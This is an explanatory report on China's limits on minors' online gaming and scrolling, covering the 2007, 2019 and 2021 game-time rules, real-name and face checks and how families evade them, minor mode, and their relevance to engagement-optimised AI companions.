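# China's limits on compulsive gaming and scrolling as a precedent for AI optimised for engagement

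## Compulsive use, engagement optimisation and who regulates them in China

Chinese authorities have restricted minors' online gaming since the 2000s, first through software built into the games and later through legal limits on playing hours. Companies enforce these limits by matching each account to a state identity record. In 2022 the authorities added rules for the software that selects what people see in feeds and short-video apps. On 15 July 2026 rules took effect for AI services that simulate a human personality and sustain an emotional exchange with the user. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft of those rules as the first use of China's anti-addiction toolkit on AI systems.

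People who argue about these policies use "addiction" for several different things, and a rule aimed at one of them can miss another.

### Hours, control and diagnosis

Long use means only a large number of hours, and heavy play is long use past a stated cut-off. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), the main study of China's limits to rely on logged playing time, sets the cut-off at more than four hours a day on six days a week. Researchers have not agreed on a figure, and other studies the paper cites start at two hours a day or 30 hours a week. The four-hour cut-off is a convention with some clinical backing, since it comes from earlier work that drew partly on focus groups with clinicians.

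Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to control and continues despite being harmed by it. Someone who plays games every evening but has never wanted to stop and suffers no harm is not a compulsive user, however long they play.

Gaming disorder has been a formal diagnosis since 2019, when the World Health Organization (WHO) added it to the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) says that clinicians may shorten this period to six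 months in severe cases and should not diagnose on frequent play alone. The diagnosis covers only games; overuse of the internet, smartphones or social media has no formal clinical status, although some people do have problems with it, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder*.

How long people play is a weak guide to whether they have a problem. *It's not just about how long you play* reviews research in which playing time and symptoms of gaming disorder have correlations of 0.17 to 0.40, so playing time accounts for roughly 3% to 16% of the variation in symptoms. Musetti and colleagues describe a group of "passionate" players who spent more than four hours a day on games but showed little psychological maladjustment, and a "preoccupied" group who reported a lot of anxiety and depression without playing for very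 long.

Long hours do raise the risk of gaming problems, however. Bediou, Cekic and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers*, cite cohort research in which young people who played more than four hours on weekdays developed gaming problems at about twice the rate of others. They also reanalysed data that followed Singaporean pupils over two years in the late 2000s. Changes in symptoms were associated with changes in playing time among pupils who did not usually play at the start, but with changes in impulsivity among the heaviest players. If that pattern holds beyond this convenience sample of twelve schools, a limit on hours would help newcomers more than the heavy players who worry legislators most.

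Professional e-sports players help test these distinctions. Pontes, Rumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the interplay between gaming disorder and functional impairments*, compared 2,599 people who said they made a living from video games with 2,599 other players, matched for age and gender. The professionals averaged almost 32 hours a week, or four and a half hours a day if spread evenly, which is past the heavy-play line. On a four-question screening test, 3.31% of them scored in the range that suggests gaming disorder, against 1.73% of the other players. They also reported more gaming-related problems (16.8% against 9.8%). The job carries a higher risk, but about 97% of the professionals did not screen positive. Respondents volunteered for an online survey and reported their own profession, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Zendle and colleagues cite interview research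 which found that intensive e-sports players had made gaming part of who they were, whereas for people with disordered play it interfered with what they wanted to be and do. In that research, this distinguished the two groups, rather than hours played.

A teenager may play for only an hour every night but want to stop and be unable to. If that hour cuts into sleep or schoolwork, the use is compulsive, even though seven hours a week is neither long use nor heavy play. A diagnosis would also require significant impairment, and *The latent profile analysis of Chinese adolescents' gaming disorder* notes that some players have the symptoms without severe impairment. China's 2019 cap of 90 minutes a day would have allowed this habit, provided the hour ended before 10 p.m., but it would have stopped a contented 17-year-old who was training for an e-sports career.

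### The dispute over the diagnosis

Specialists still disagree about whether gaming disorder is a condition in its own right. Musetti and colleagues report that most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported its inclusion in the ICD-11, while opposition came mainly from media psychology. The United States also objected because it considered the evidence not yet sufficient, according to Health Policy Watch's *Including Gaming Disorder In Official WHO Classification Receives Civil Society Support*. The American Psychiatric Association still lists "internet gaming disorder" only as a candidate for future editions of its manual, as *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* explains. According to the University of Jyväskylä guide, roughly half of experts support using the diagnosis clinically.

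The critics mainly argue that problem gaming is usually a way of coping with something else. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 Singaporean adolescents in which the symptoms made more sense as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They also cite research in which 60.4% of the people diagnosed had a different diagnostic status a year later, although that sample contained many mild cases. Critics add that the label can stigmatise ordinary players and add to a moral panic.

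*Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues) defended the diagnosis on clinical and public health grounds, in reply to a paper that had called its scientific basis weak. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) answers the coping argument by saying that overlap with other conditions is common throughout psychiatry and that a coping habit can grow into a disorder. Brain studies give the diagnosis some further support. Most find similarities with gambling and substance-use disorders, but Musetti and colleagues also cite one that found no significant difference between regular players and those who met the American criteria.

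None of this gives a reliable count of how many young people are affected. Nagata and colleagues report a prevalence of 6% to 10% among adolescents and young adults worldwide, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. One of the meta-analyses they include found a worldwide prevalence of 3.05%, which fell to 1.96% when limited to studies with stricter sampling. A government that justifies a policy by the prevalence of gaming disorder is therefore relying on weak evidence. The case for acting on compulsive use is less vulnerable, because both camps accept that some people have real problems with games.

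Musetti and colleagues raise a problem that is especially relevant to China. A player locked out by the rules after a short session has little chance to show growing tolerance or loss of control, which are among the signs that screening tests measure. Scores could therefore fall under a one-hour cap even if the player's underlying problem hasn't changed.

### Engagement optimisation

The concepts so far describe users. Engagement optimisation describes products: it means designing or training a product to raise time spent, messages sent or return visits. In its simplest form, the software considers every output *x* that it could show next and predicts two things for the user in question, the minutes the user will spend, *T*(*x*), and the probability that the user will come back tomorrow, *R*(*x*). It then picks the *x* with the highest score:

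score(*x*) = *T*(*x*) + *λR*(*x*)

The weight *λ* sets how many minutes a return is worth when it is certain to happen. The output may be a video in a feed or a reply from a chatbot.

Working systems use more signals than these. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that platforms usually infer what people like from dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. YouTube at first relied heavily on clicks and later turned to watch time, possibly because clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. According to *Agentic AI*, it is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better.

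The score does not include what the user would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why this omission matters even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. It compares such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would disappear.

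In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Every item has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still use up time.

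In an invented example, an item is worth 1.5 units to the reflective self while its interest lasts, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1 unit, and *q* is 0.9. On average ten items are then worth watching, for a gain of 5. After that the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, at a loss of 1 each. With *p* at 0.5, the session lasts 11 items and the user ends up 4 ahead. If the platform tunes its feed until *p* reaches 0.8, its figures improve because the session lengthens to 14 items, but the user's gain shrinks to 1. At 0.9 the session would last 19 items and leave the user 4 worse off, so a user who can foresee this stays away altogether.

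Longer sessions can also be good for users. If the platform had kept *p* at 0.5 and found material that raised *q* to 0.95, the session would have grown to 21 items and the gain to 9. Session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Engagement optimisation and compulsive use also need separate names because engagement optimisation can lead either to compulsive use or to long use that people are glad of.

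There is some evidence of this gap in practice. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, ran a ten-day trial on YouTube Shorts with 15 people. One group received regular prompts to reflect on what they wanted to watch, and the software adjusted their feeds to match. The comparison group could also state preferences, but had to do so unprompted. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the first group's feeds and 20.3% of the second's. The trial was tiny, and because the software changed the feeds as well as prompting reflection, the effect of the prompts alone is unknown. Industry engineers have found the same gap. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) cites work in which direct surveys revealed interests that watch time, likes and shares had missed. *Recommended Selves* (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, meaning which of their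 own desires people would rather not have. For example, someone who clicks on celebrity gossip every day may wish they didn't.

### Regulators and legal instruments

In China, which agency is responsible depends on the product. The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) oversees games, which Chinese authorities treat as publications. It issued the 2019 and 2021 notices that set the hour caps, and press and publication offices at every level of government deal with companies that fail to comply (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*). The government also has strong commercial leverage over companies, because a game cannot legally be released without a licence and the government has repeatedly paused approvals.

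The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online platforms and has become the lead regulator for AI. It often acts jointly with other bodies, as when it issued the 2026 measures on emotional AI with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator.

These bodies issue rules of different legal rank. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental measures, which rank below both and take their authority from them. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the 2026 measures, Article 1 follows this order, citing three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information before the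 State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. Agencies also publish notices and other normative documents, which 解, 任 and 周 (2026) list alongside departmental measures in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, their survey of China's AI rules. English-language commentary tends to call all of these "regulations".

A technical standard turns a general duty into something an engineer can test. Singer and Sheehan give the example of the 2023 measures on generative AI, which made broad demands on what models may produce but set no benchmarks. Several months later TC260, the CAC's standards committee, published procedures for testing training data and outputs. The rule on labelling AI-generated content and its national standard took effect on the same day in September 2025. Much of what a company has to build can therefore depend on a standard, which ranks below the measure itself.

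The main rules since 2005 are listed below. The gaming dates come from Yang and colleagues and Zendle and colleagues, and the dates of the AI and algorithm measures come from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

| Date | Rule | Issuing body | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Development standard for anti-addiction systems in online games | Press and publication authority | Technical standard |
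| November 2019 | Notice on preventing minors' addiction to online games | NPPA | Notice |
| 2020 | Law on the Protection of Minors, revised | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law |
| September 2021 | Notice tightening the limits on minors' gaming | NPPA | Notice |
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and other departments | Departmental measure |
| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | CAC and other departments | Departmental measure |
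| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC and other departments | Departmental measure |
| January 2024 | Regulations on the protection of minors online | State Council | Administrative regulation |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services | CAC and four other departments | Departmental measure |

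## Hour caps on minors' gaming

### Lower rewards for long sessions

China's first national limit on minors' gaming reduced what players could earn inside a game once they had been online for several hours, but did not force anyone to stop. The press regulator drew up a technical standard in June 2005 and told seven large game companies to develop the software. In March 2007 the regulator and seven other bodies, including the education and public security ministries, ordered every online game to adopt it. The system, often called the "anti-fatigue" system in English, went into full operation that July.

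The standard, *网络游戏防沉迷系统开发标准* ("development standard for online game anti-addiction systems"), required games to track each minor's total time online. Players received full rewards for the first three hours. From three to five hours, everything they gained was halved, including experience points, titles, equipment and virtual currency, and after five hours they gained nothing. A session of five hours or more therefore brought the same rewards as four hours at the full rate. Warnings appeared every hour at first, every 30 minutes after the third hour and every 15 minutes after the fifth, but players could ignore them and keep playing. Five hours offline reset the total to zero.

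The officials behind the standard reasoned that because most Chinese games of the time rewarded time spent online, players would lose interest in long sessions that earned nothing. They considered three hours harmless and pointed out that a game of Go can take two or three. But the limit reset after five hours of rest, so a child could play three sessions a day, or nine hours, at the full reward rate. The penalty would also have had little effect in games that people played for the match itself.

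This system had been compulsory since 2007, though some economics papers treat the years before 2019 as free of limits. Harris Sliwoski, a law firm, describes the scheme of that period as one for PC games. Fortune's *Tencent is rationing game time for Chinese kids due to addiction fears* (2017) reported that Tencent, China's largest game company, had also begun to set its own limits on children's playing time. A comparison of playing time before and after 2019 therefore measures a change from weak limits to stronger ones.

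### The daily quota of 2019

The NPPA began requiring companies to cut off minors' play in a notice that took effect on 1 November 2019. According to AppInChina's English translation (2019), the notice barred companies from providing games to minors between 22:00 and 08:00, and limited minors' play at other times to three hours a day on statutory holidays and 90 minutes on other days.

Sources disagree about the weekend limit. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, reads the notice as allowing three hours on Saturdays and Sundays, for a total of 13.5 hours in a normal week. But the notice allows three hours only on statutory holidays, which do not include ordinary weekends, so the correct total is 10.5 hours. The NPPA's next notice, in 2021, lists Saturdays and Sundays separately from statutory holidays. Chen, in *Tencent Games cuts screen time for minors again following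 government guidelines*, also reports that Tencent's game Honor of Kings would cut minors off after 90 minutes on both weekdays and weekends.

The same notice limited spending. Companies may not take payments from children under eight. Children aged eight to 15 may pay up to 50 yuan at a time and 200 yuan a month, and those aged 16 or 17 may pay up to 100 yuan at a time and 400 yuan a month. These limits apply to each company separately, so a 15-year-old who plays games from three companies may spend up to 600 yuan a month. An NPPA official said the amounts drew on the age categories in civil law, surveys of parents and what minors were already paying (interview translated in Kuhns, 2019, *Clarifications on "Notice on Preventing Minors from Addiction to Online Games"*).

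Fang, Wu and Yang (2026) report in *Development Positioning, Existing Problems, and Innovation Pathways of the Minor Protection Mode* that 45.3% of minors surveyed in 2025 did not know about the spending limits, while 30.5% called them very effective. Only 5.2% said they could get around them. These are children's own accounts, so they do not show how much money the limits saved families.

Two other provisions of the 2019 notice receive less attention. The first let companies offer an unregistered "trial mode" of up to an hour, once every 15 days on the same device. The second required them to change the content, functions or rules of games that proved excessively addictive. This requirement concerns how companies design games, but the notice includes no test for excessive addictiveness.

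The night ban has a firmer legal basis than the daily quota because the legislature wrote the ban into the Law on the Protection of Minors in 2020, while the quota stayed in an agency notice. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) observed that the National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) had issued several such documents on running online games but no departmental measure devoted to the subject. The NPPA published a draft measure in December 2023.

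### The fixed hour of 2021

On 1 September 2021, a new notice replaced the quota with a fixed hour. The notice, given in English in Sabio's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021), allows gaming companies to serve minors only from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and statutory holidays. This cut the allowance in a normal week by 71%, from 10.5 hours to three, an amount officials in 2007 had considered harmless in a single sitting. The notice also ended the trial mode but left the spending limits in place.

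Suppose a 15-year-old wants to play on a Friday evening. The player logs in to an account registered under a legal name and identity number, which the company checks against the NPPA's national verification system. The system's user manual for companies, *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户手册*, requires both the game's operator and its distributors to connect, and the system's result is authoritative. Because the identity record shows the player's age, the company knows the player is a minor and must refuse entry at 19:55 but may allow it at 20:00.

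At 21:00 the company must stop serving the account. The notice makes no exception for a match in progress. It does not require a countdown or closing screen, so the company can decide whether to warn the player. The player can return at 20:00 on Saturday and again on Sunday, then not until the following Friday unless there is a public holiday.

The rule does not apply to adults or to offline games, including many single-player console games. An NPPA official quoted in Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021) said that parents and children could decide how long to spend on offline games. Xiao adds that games on foreign servers remain unregulated. Minors can also get around the cap by borrowing or buying an adult's account.

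The rule covers small online games, but enforcement is harder because there are so many of them. According to Xinhua, the NPPA checked more than 10,000 games in 2020 and admonished or otherwise dealt with more than 50 companies. In April 2023, three and a half years after the night ban began, officials in Xiamen inspected a small app that offered other companies' games. Their case report describes three games in which a minor's account could be used to play and make payments after 22:00.

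### How the three designs differ

Cutting rewards gives players less reason to keep playing but leaves the decision to stop with them, so a child halfway through a match with friends can finish it. But someone has to define "reward" for every type of game, and a child who finds it hard to stop may keep playing without rewards. The 2007 system in effect relied on self-control, which compulsive players have little of.

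A daily quota doesn't depend on self-control, and it still lets a family choose when the child plays. But it is hard to enforce if each company can track only its own games, because a child can spend 90 minutes in one company's game and then open another's. The NPPA knew this in 2019, when an official told reporters that the agency planned an exchange of playing-time data so that it could restrict each minor's total across platforms.

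A fixed hour removes the need to add up a child's minutes across different companies' games, because all play must fall between 20:00 and 21:00. It is also much easier to inspect. The Xiamen officials, who were enforcing the night ban, which works the same way, needed only 35 minutes to check the app remotely. To catch a breach of the 90-minute quota, they would have had to play for an hour and a half or obtain the company's logs.

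The fixed hour is convenient for regulators but worse for children. A teenager who has a music lesson at eight on Fridays loses a third of the week's gaming time. Xiao suggests that one longer session a week, at a time the child chooses, might suit schoolwork better and teach time management, but nobody had tested this when the notice came out. Xiao also warned that the fixed hour could overload servers, since all minors would log in at once.

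The fixed hour weakened some engagement optimisation for minors who stay within the cap, although the rule does not mention it and its drafters may not have planned it. To increase return visits, many games give a bonus for logging in every day or sell a "season pass" that rewards players who keep at a game for weeks. Xiao points out that minors could no longer collect daily bonuses and that season passes would lose their appeal, because minors would never have time to complete them.

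### The state's reasons

In the interview that Kuhns translates, officials said the NPPA based the 2019 quota mainly on the time children need for sleep, study, meals and sport, and distinguished holidays from other days. Eyesight was another concern. WNYC's *China Introduces Restrictions On Video Games For Minors* recounts that President Xi Jinping called in 2018 for action on the number of short-sighted children and partly blamed video games.

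In 2021 the NPPA put more weight on parents' complaints. An NPPA official said in an interview printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2021) that many parents had described gaming as damaging their children's studies and health. According to China Daily, many of these parents found the 2019 limits too loose. The official also said that minors have poor self-control, but acknowledged that some online games can help their development, much as sport, programming or chess does. World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021) quotes an NPPA spokesperson who linked children's health to a national purpose, raising a generation for "the era of national rejuvenation".

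It is hard to tell from the regulator's account alone how widely parents shared these complaints. Xiao noted at the time that no one had yet studied what Chinese parents, teachers and children thought of the limits. Parents plausibly did complain, but that does not show that most of them wanted a fixed hour as the remedy.

It probably helped that minors brought in little money. According to Tencent figures cited by Xiao, players under 16 accounted for 2.6% of the company's gross receipts from games in China in the second quarter of 2021. Tencent did not publish a figure for those aged 16 and 17. Huang (2021), in *China goes where few parents dare to tread*, however, called the restrictions a blow to the world's largest mobile gaming market. Xiao thought some companies might do better to give up on underage players, since checking them could cost more than they spent.

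### Youth mode and minor mode

Video needed another approach, because people can often watch without an account that states their age. In 2019 the CAC guided short-video platforms to introduce a "youth mode", a restricted version of the app with limits on viewing hours. A parent or child usually had to switch it on. In September 2021 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, began applying youth mode automatically to users under 14 who had registered with their real names, limiting them to 40 minutes a day and blocking access from 22:00 to 06:00.

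Since January 2024, the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online have placed a general duty on providers to offer a minors' mode. According to an official briefing published by Zhengzhou Municipal Government, providers must also change content, functions or rules that could lead to addiction, and report publicly each year on their work against it. The regulations do not require families to use the mode.

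The CAC then extended the idea from single apps to the whole phone. The Independent's *China seeks to limit children to two hours a day* reported that the CAC's 2023 draft guidelines proposed daily limits of 40 minutes for children under eight, one hour for those aged eight to 15 and two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds, with no access from 22:00 to 06:00. *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?* (Li, 2023) noted that parents would have to approve the restricted mode first, and that some critics saw the plan as a way to limit young people's access to information.

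The final guidelines came out in November 2024. Magzter's *Curbing Social Media Usage Among Children* reports limits of one to two hours for most services. Parents can change these defaults, and a CAC official stressed in answers published by Xinhua (2024) that the restrictions were not compulsory. One switch puts the phone, its apps and its app store into minor mode together. The phone keeps a single total of time used, so a child can no longer restart the count by opening another app, as was possible under app-by-app limits. Emergency and educational services do not count towards the total. Honor, Xiaomi, other phone makers, Douyin and WeChat had adopted the system by April 2025, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025).

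In September 2026 the CAC published draft State Council rules, *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定*, that would allow children under 16 to use online games, video, social media and some AI services only in minor mode. Yuan Ningning, a legal scholar, told CCTV News in *视频丨未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026) that platforms already had to provide the mode, but parents and children had mostly decided whether to use it. The draft would require platforms to switch users to minor mode after identifying them as under 16. Public comments closed on 17 October.

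| Limit | What it restricts | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fatigue system, 2007 | Rewards halved after 3 hours, none after 5 | Yes, for game companies |
| NPPA notice, 2019 | 90 minutes a day, 3 hours on statutory holidays, none from 22:00 to 08:00; spending limits by age | Yes, for game companies |
| NPPA notice, 2021 | Play only from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, weekends and statutory holidays | Yes, for game companies |
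| Minor mode, 2024 guidelines | Default limits of one to two hours for most services | Providers must offer a mode; a parent switches it on and can change the limits |
| Draft State Council rules, 2026 | Minor mode for under-16s; no number of hours | Would be, for platforms |

### Criticism within China

Minor mode, the voluntary version, is not widely used. In a survey reported by Fang and colleagues, 23.9% of minors said they often or always used it, while 48.3% had never used it or did not know about it. Only 27% of parents often turned it on. These low figures could reflect poor publicity as well as dislike of the mode, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

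Fang and colleagues at Beijing Normal University mainly blame the design of minor mode. Children go online above all for videos, games and chat, but the mode offers them popular science and school lessons and closes many social and creative functions. It treats teenagers much like small children. The researchers also argue that platforms have little commercial reason to improve a product that earns them almost nothing. Other Chinese researchers they cite go further, saying that children learn from a mode built on blocking to accept control passively, which leaves them less able to judge risks for themselves.

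The researchers nevertheless support age limits, along with more freedom for teenagers, better content and stronger checks on who is using the service. The Chinese experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) were more supportive, and praised the draft for treating age groups differently. Foreign legal scholars have paid more attention to the burden. Craven (2024), in *Kids, No Phones at the Dinner Table*, considers the 2023 proposal a significant imposition on both children and technology companies, and examines it against a possible international right to the internet.

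The 2026 draft responds to low use of minor mode by imposing requirements on companies, though it also encourages them to add better content. Phone makers would have to build in protection against bypassing the mode, and the telecoms regulator would test it before licensing a phone for China's networks. Platforms would have to improve how they recognise minors, using identity documents, the state's digital identity service, one-time face checks and signs in users' behaviour. Penalties include fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to ten times a company's illegal income if that income reaches 1 million yuan.

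## Real-name checks and how minors evade them

A limit for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors. Chinese game companies find this out through real-name verification, which matches accounts to state identity records.

Real-name checks can confirm three things. A record check confirms that a name and identity number belong to a real person. An owner check confirms that the person opening the account is the person in the record. A player check confirms that the same person is playing now. Companies added these checks roughly in that order, and children have mostly got round the limits by exploiting whichever check was missing.

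### From typed numbers to face scans

At first, games accepted whatever identity number a player typed in, so a child could use a parent's number or make one up in the right format. From October 2011 companies had to send players' details to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which compared them with police records. This caught made-up numbers, but a child could still use a parent's. Tencent began stricter checks against police data in 2018, starting with Honor of Kings.

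Some games also began to scan faces, with uneven results. Shen reports in *Anti-addiction measures in games need to be stricter* that the China Consumer Association found some games from Tencent and NetEase, another of China's largest game companies, failed to limit minors adequately.

In 2021 the state's national verification system took over the record check, so companies could no longer choose a lenient check of their own. They also could not serve anyone who had not registered under a real name, according to Fortune (2021). Wang's *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming* lists fines and licence suspensions among the penalties.

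The national system checks names against ID numbers, so companies use facial recognition to check who is playing. Qiao, writing in a student magazine in Hong Kong, reported that from August 2021 players had to upload an identity card and scan their face when they first logged in. Practice varied, and some games still required only an ID number years later. Tencent had also started scanning the faces of people using adults' accounts late at night. It treated anyone who refused or failed the scan as a minor.

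Tencent has since developed that early player check further. 游戏工委与伽马数据's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), a report on the protection of minors by the industry's own association and the research firm Gamma Data, says that by 2024 Tencent was using software to pick out accounts that a minor was probably using. It had also added checks aimed at adults who scan their face for a child. In July 2026 Tencent announced a system that rates the risk of each session from the player's behaviour. The system can then check the player's voice and apparent age, and look for signs that someone else is doing the face scan for them. 紫牛新闻's *腾讯游戏发布2026暑期未保专项，升级AI双引擎防沉迷模式* (2026) describes borrowed accounts and stand-in scans as problems the whole industry still faces, but gives no error rates for the new system.

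### What each evasion exploits

Minors can use a relative's identity number to pass the check in any game that only checks identity records. One girl said that her game did not scan faces and that she had long known her mother's number by heart. Tong (2024), a 17-year-old intern at a legal aid centre for young people in Beijing, interviewed her and 109 other minors for *县域未成年人网络消费调研报告*, a study of internet use in county towns and villages.

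Owner checks require the relative's face as well, but relatives often provide it. Some do so knowingly, particularly older siblings and cousins who play games themselves. Others do not know what the scan is for. Several children had told their parents that it was for a school questionnaire. Of the 81 interviewees who had registered with a relative's identity, 72 said the relative did not know. In these cases the owner check correctly matched the adult's face to the record, but the adult was not the person who would be playing.

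Repeated face scans make it harder for minors to play under someone else's identity. Qiao describes an 11-year-old who had registered with his 18-year-old brother's ID card and face. Because the game sometimes asked for another scan, he could play only when his brother was nearby.

Only a player check can catch a minor using a rented or bought account, because a real adult passes the record and owner checks before handing the account over. Soon after the 2021 limits began, sellers were renting out adult accounts for as little as 33 yuan for two hours, according to The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers* (2021).

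Minors can also avoid the Chinese checks altogether. Wang mentions foreign app-store regions and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Tong found that many children played PUBG Mobile, a shooting game that has no licence in China and asks for no Chinese identity. In one group of 104 pupils in Anhui province, 31 played it. Minors can also play games from small developers that ignore the rules. Zendle and colleagues counted more than a million game identifiers in their data, probably from tens of thousands of companies, and doubted that the companies or the authorities could run robust checks on that scale. They could not test how much account sharing, VPNs or non-compliant companies each contributed to their results.

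A child who registers with a parent's identity also escapes other protections, such as spending limits, because the company treats the child as an adult. 网易's *13岁女孩沉迷乙游，三个月刷掉家长近三万* retells a case from CCTV, the state broadcaster, about a 13-year-old in Ningbo who used her mother's card to join an adults-only romance game. She spent more than 7,000 yuan between September and December 2025. If she had registered as herself in a game open to minors, she could have spent no more than 200 yuan a month. When her mother took the account away, she bought another that an adult had already verified.

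### How common evasion is

Surveys give very different answers, partly because they ask different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Niko Partners, 2022 | 1,000 parents and 250 teenagers | 82% of parents had lent an adult's ID; 29% of young players exceeded three hours a week |
| Industry report, 2023 | Size not given in press coverage | 46.5% used someone else's identity or shared, bought or rented accounts; 32.9% used their own ID |
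| Tong, 2024 | 1,108 pupils in four provinces | 77% had registered with someone else's details |
| Beijing News Think Tank, 2024 | 1,156 parents of children aged 8 to 18 | 58.5% had given their child their ID details |
| Industry report, 2024 | More than 5,000 questionnaires to parents and minors | 25% of young players got round the three-hour limit |

South China Morning Post's *China’s young video gamers deterred by Beijing’s harsh rules, but loopholes remain* (2022) gives the results of the 2022 survey by Niko Partners, a market research firm, and Sixth Tone's *China’s Gaming Limit on Minors Sees 40 Million Fewer Players* (2022) gives the sample sizes. Zhao's *Parents help children dodge time limits on online games* (2024) gives the 2023 industry figures and the Beijing News results.

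The 82% includes parents who lent an ID once, even if their child now plays for an hour on Saturdays. The 25% covers only children who said how they would get past the limit in a week when they wanted to play longer. It combines four answers: switching to an older relative's account (10.07%), using a relative's details to lift the restriction (7.17%), getting another adult to pass the check (5.29%) and buying or renting an account (2.39%). Children may also have under-reported their evasion, and the industry association that published the report has an interest in showing that the limits work.

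Tong's figure is probably too high as a national estimate. Almost half of the pupils had parents who had worked away from home for more than a month in the past year, which leaves many children with grandparents. But Tong took care to get honest answers, talking to each class beforehand and trying to persuade teachers to leave the room. The 23% who had not used someone else's details included pupils who played no games, so the rate among players was higher.

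Another figure, that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts, has no clear source. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang) attributes it to reports from parents and students but cites no survey. The closest match is in the 2024 industry report, where 33.64% of parents said they had used their own ID to register an account for their child. If that is the source, the figure is a share of parents, not of minors. The 2023 report has a similar figure, 32.9%, but it refers to children who had registered honestly. The surveys in the table are safer to cite than "a third".

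Despite these differences, the surveys all show that evasion mostly happens within the family. In Tong's survey, 56.59% of pupils had used a parent's details and 12.82% a grandparent's, while only 1.44% had paid an online seller for verification. Even in the industry report, only 7.29% of parents said that their child had rented or bought an account.

Many parents help their children evade the checks because they don't share the regulator's view of the problem. In the industry report, 59.07% of parents didn't mind their children playing as long as the children did not become addicted, and about half worried that strict control would cause more conflict at home. The fixed hour also doesn't suit some families. Zhao quotes a grandmother in Beijing whose two granddaughters play under her ID because they are usually doing homework, practising music or playing outside between eight and nine in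 the evening. More than half of Tong's pupils said they would register honestly if they could play for nine hours a week at times they chose. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a looser cap might make the identity checks more reliable.

### Enforcement

Officials have inspected games and punished companies since before the 2021 limits, and outside testers now compare the largest titles. 南财合规科技研究院's *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022), a test of 20 mobile games by a research institute within a financial media group, found that many still let players in through rented or bought accounts, despite slight improvement. The average score had risen to 79.1 out of 100 by the 2024 round. One game failed, and Honor of Kings tied for first with 95, according to 环球网's *机构发布24年手游防沉迷测评* (2024). Few companies besides Tencent asked for a guardian's consent after verifying a child's identity.

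Companies have also taken action against the trade in accounts. The China Project reports that Tencent sued more than 20 account-rental and trading businesses, but rentals continued. In 2023 a Shanghai court ruled on a "boosting" app, on which players pay others to raise their rank. The case drew wide public attention, according to zgm.cn. Boosting can let minors get around the limits because a minor paid to boost plays on the customer's adult account. During one school-holiday campaign in 2024, NetEase had more than 10,000 listings for adult accounts and related services removed from trading sites and dealt with 3.8 million suspicious registrations in its own games.

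Lawsuits against websites that rent out accounts are useful, but they address the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is relatives, such as grandparents, who let children use their phones, and companies are unlikely to sue them.

Tencent's best-known evidence of success is the share of playing time that comes from minors. Zendle and colleagues cite 6.4% for September 2020. An industry report from November 2022 put the share at 0.7%, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective*. Smaller companies have reported lower figures more recently. Shengqu Games reported in 2024 that under-18s made up 0.0559% of registered users on its own platform and 0.0027% of payments, both half the previous year's level. Kingnet reported that 0.04% of its users were minors, but it has refused to register any since 2021.

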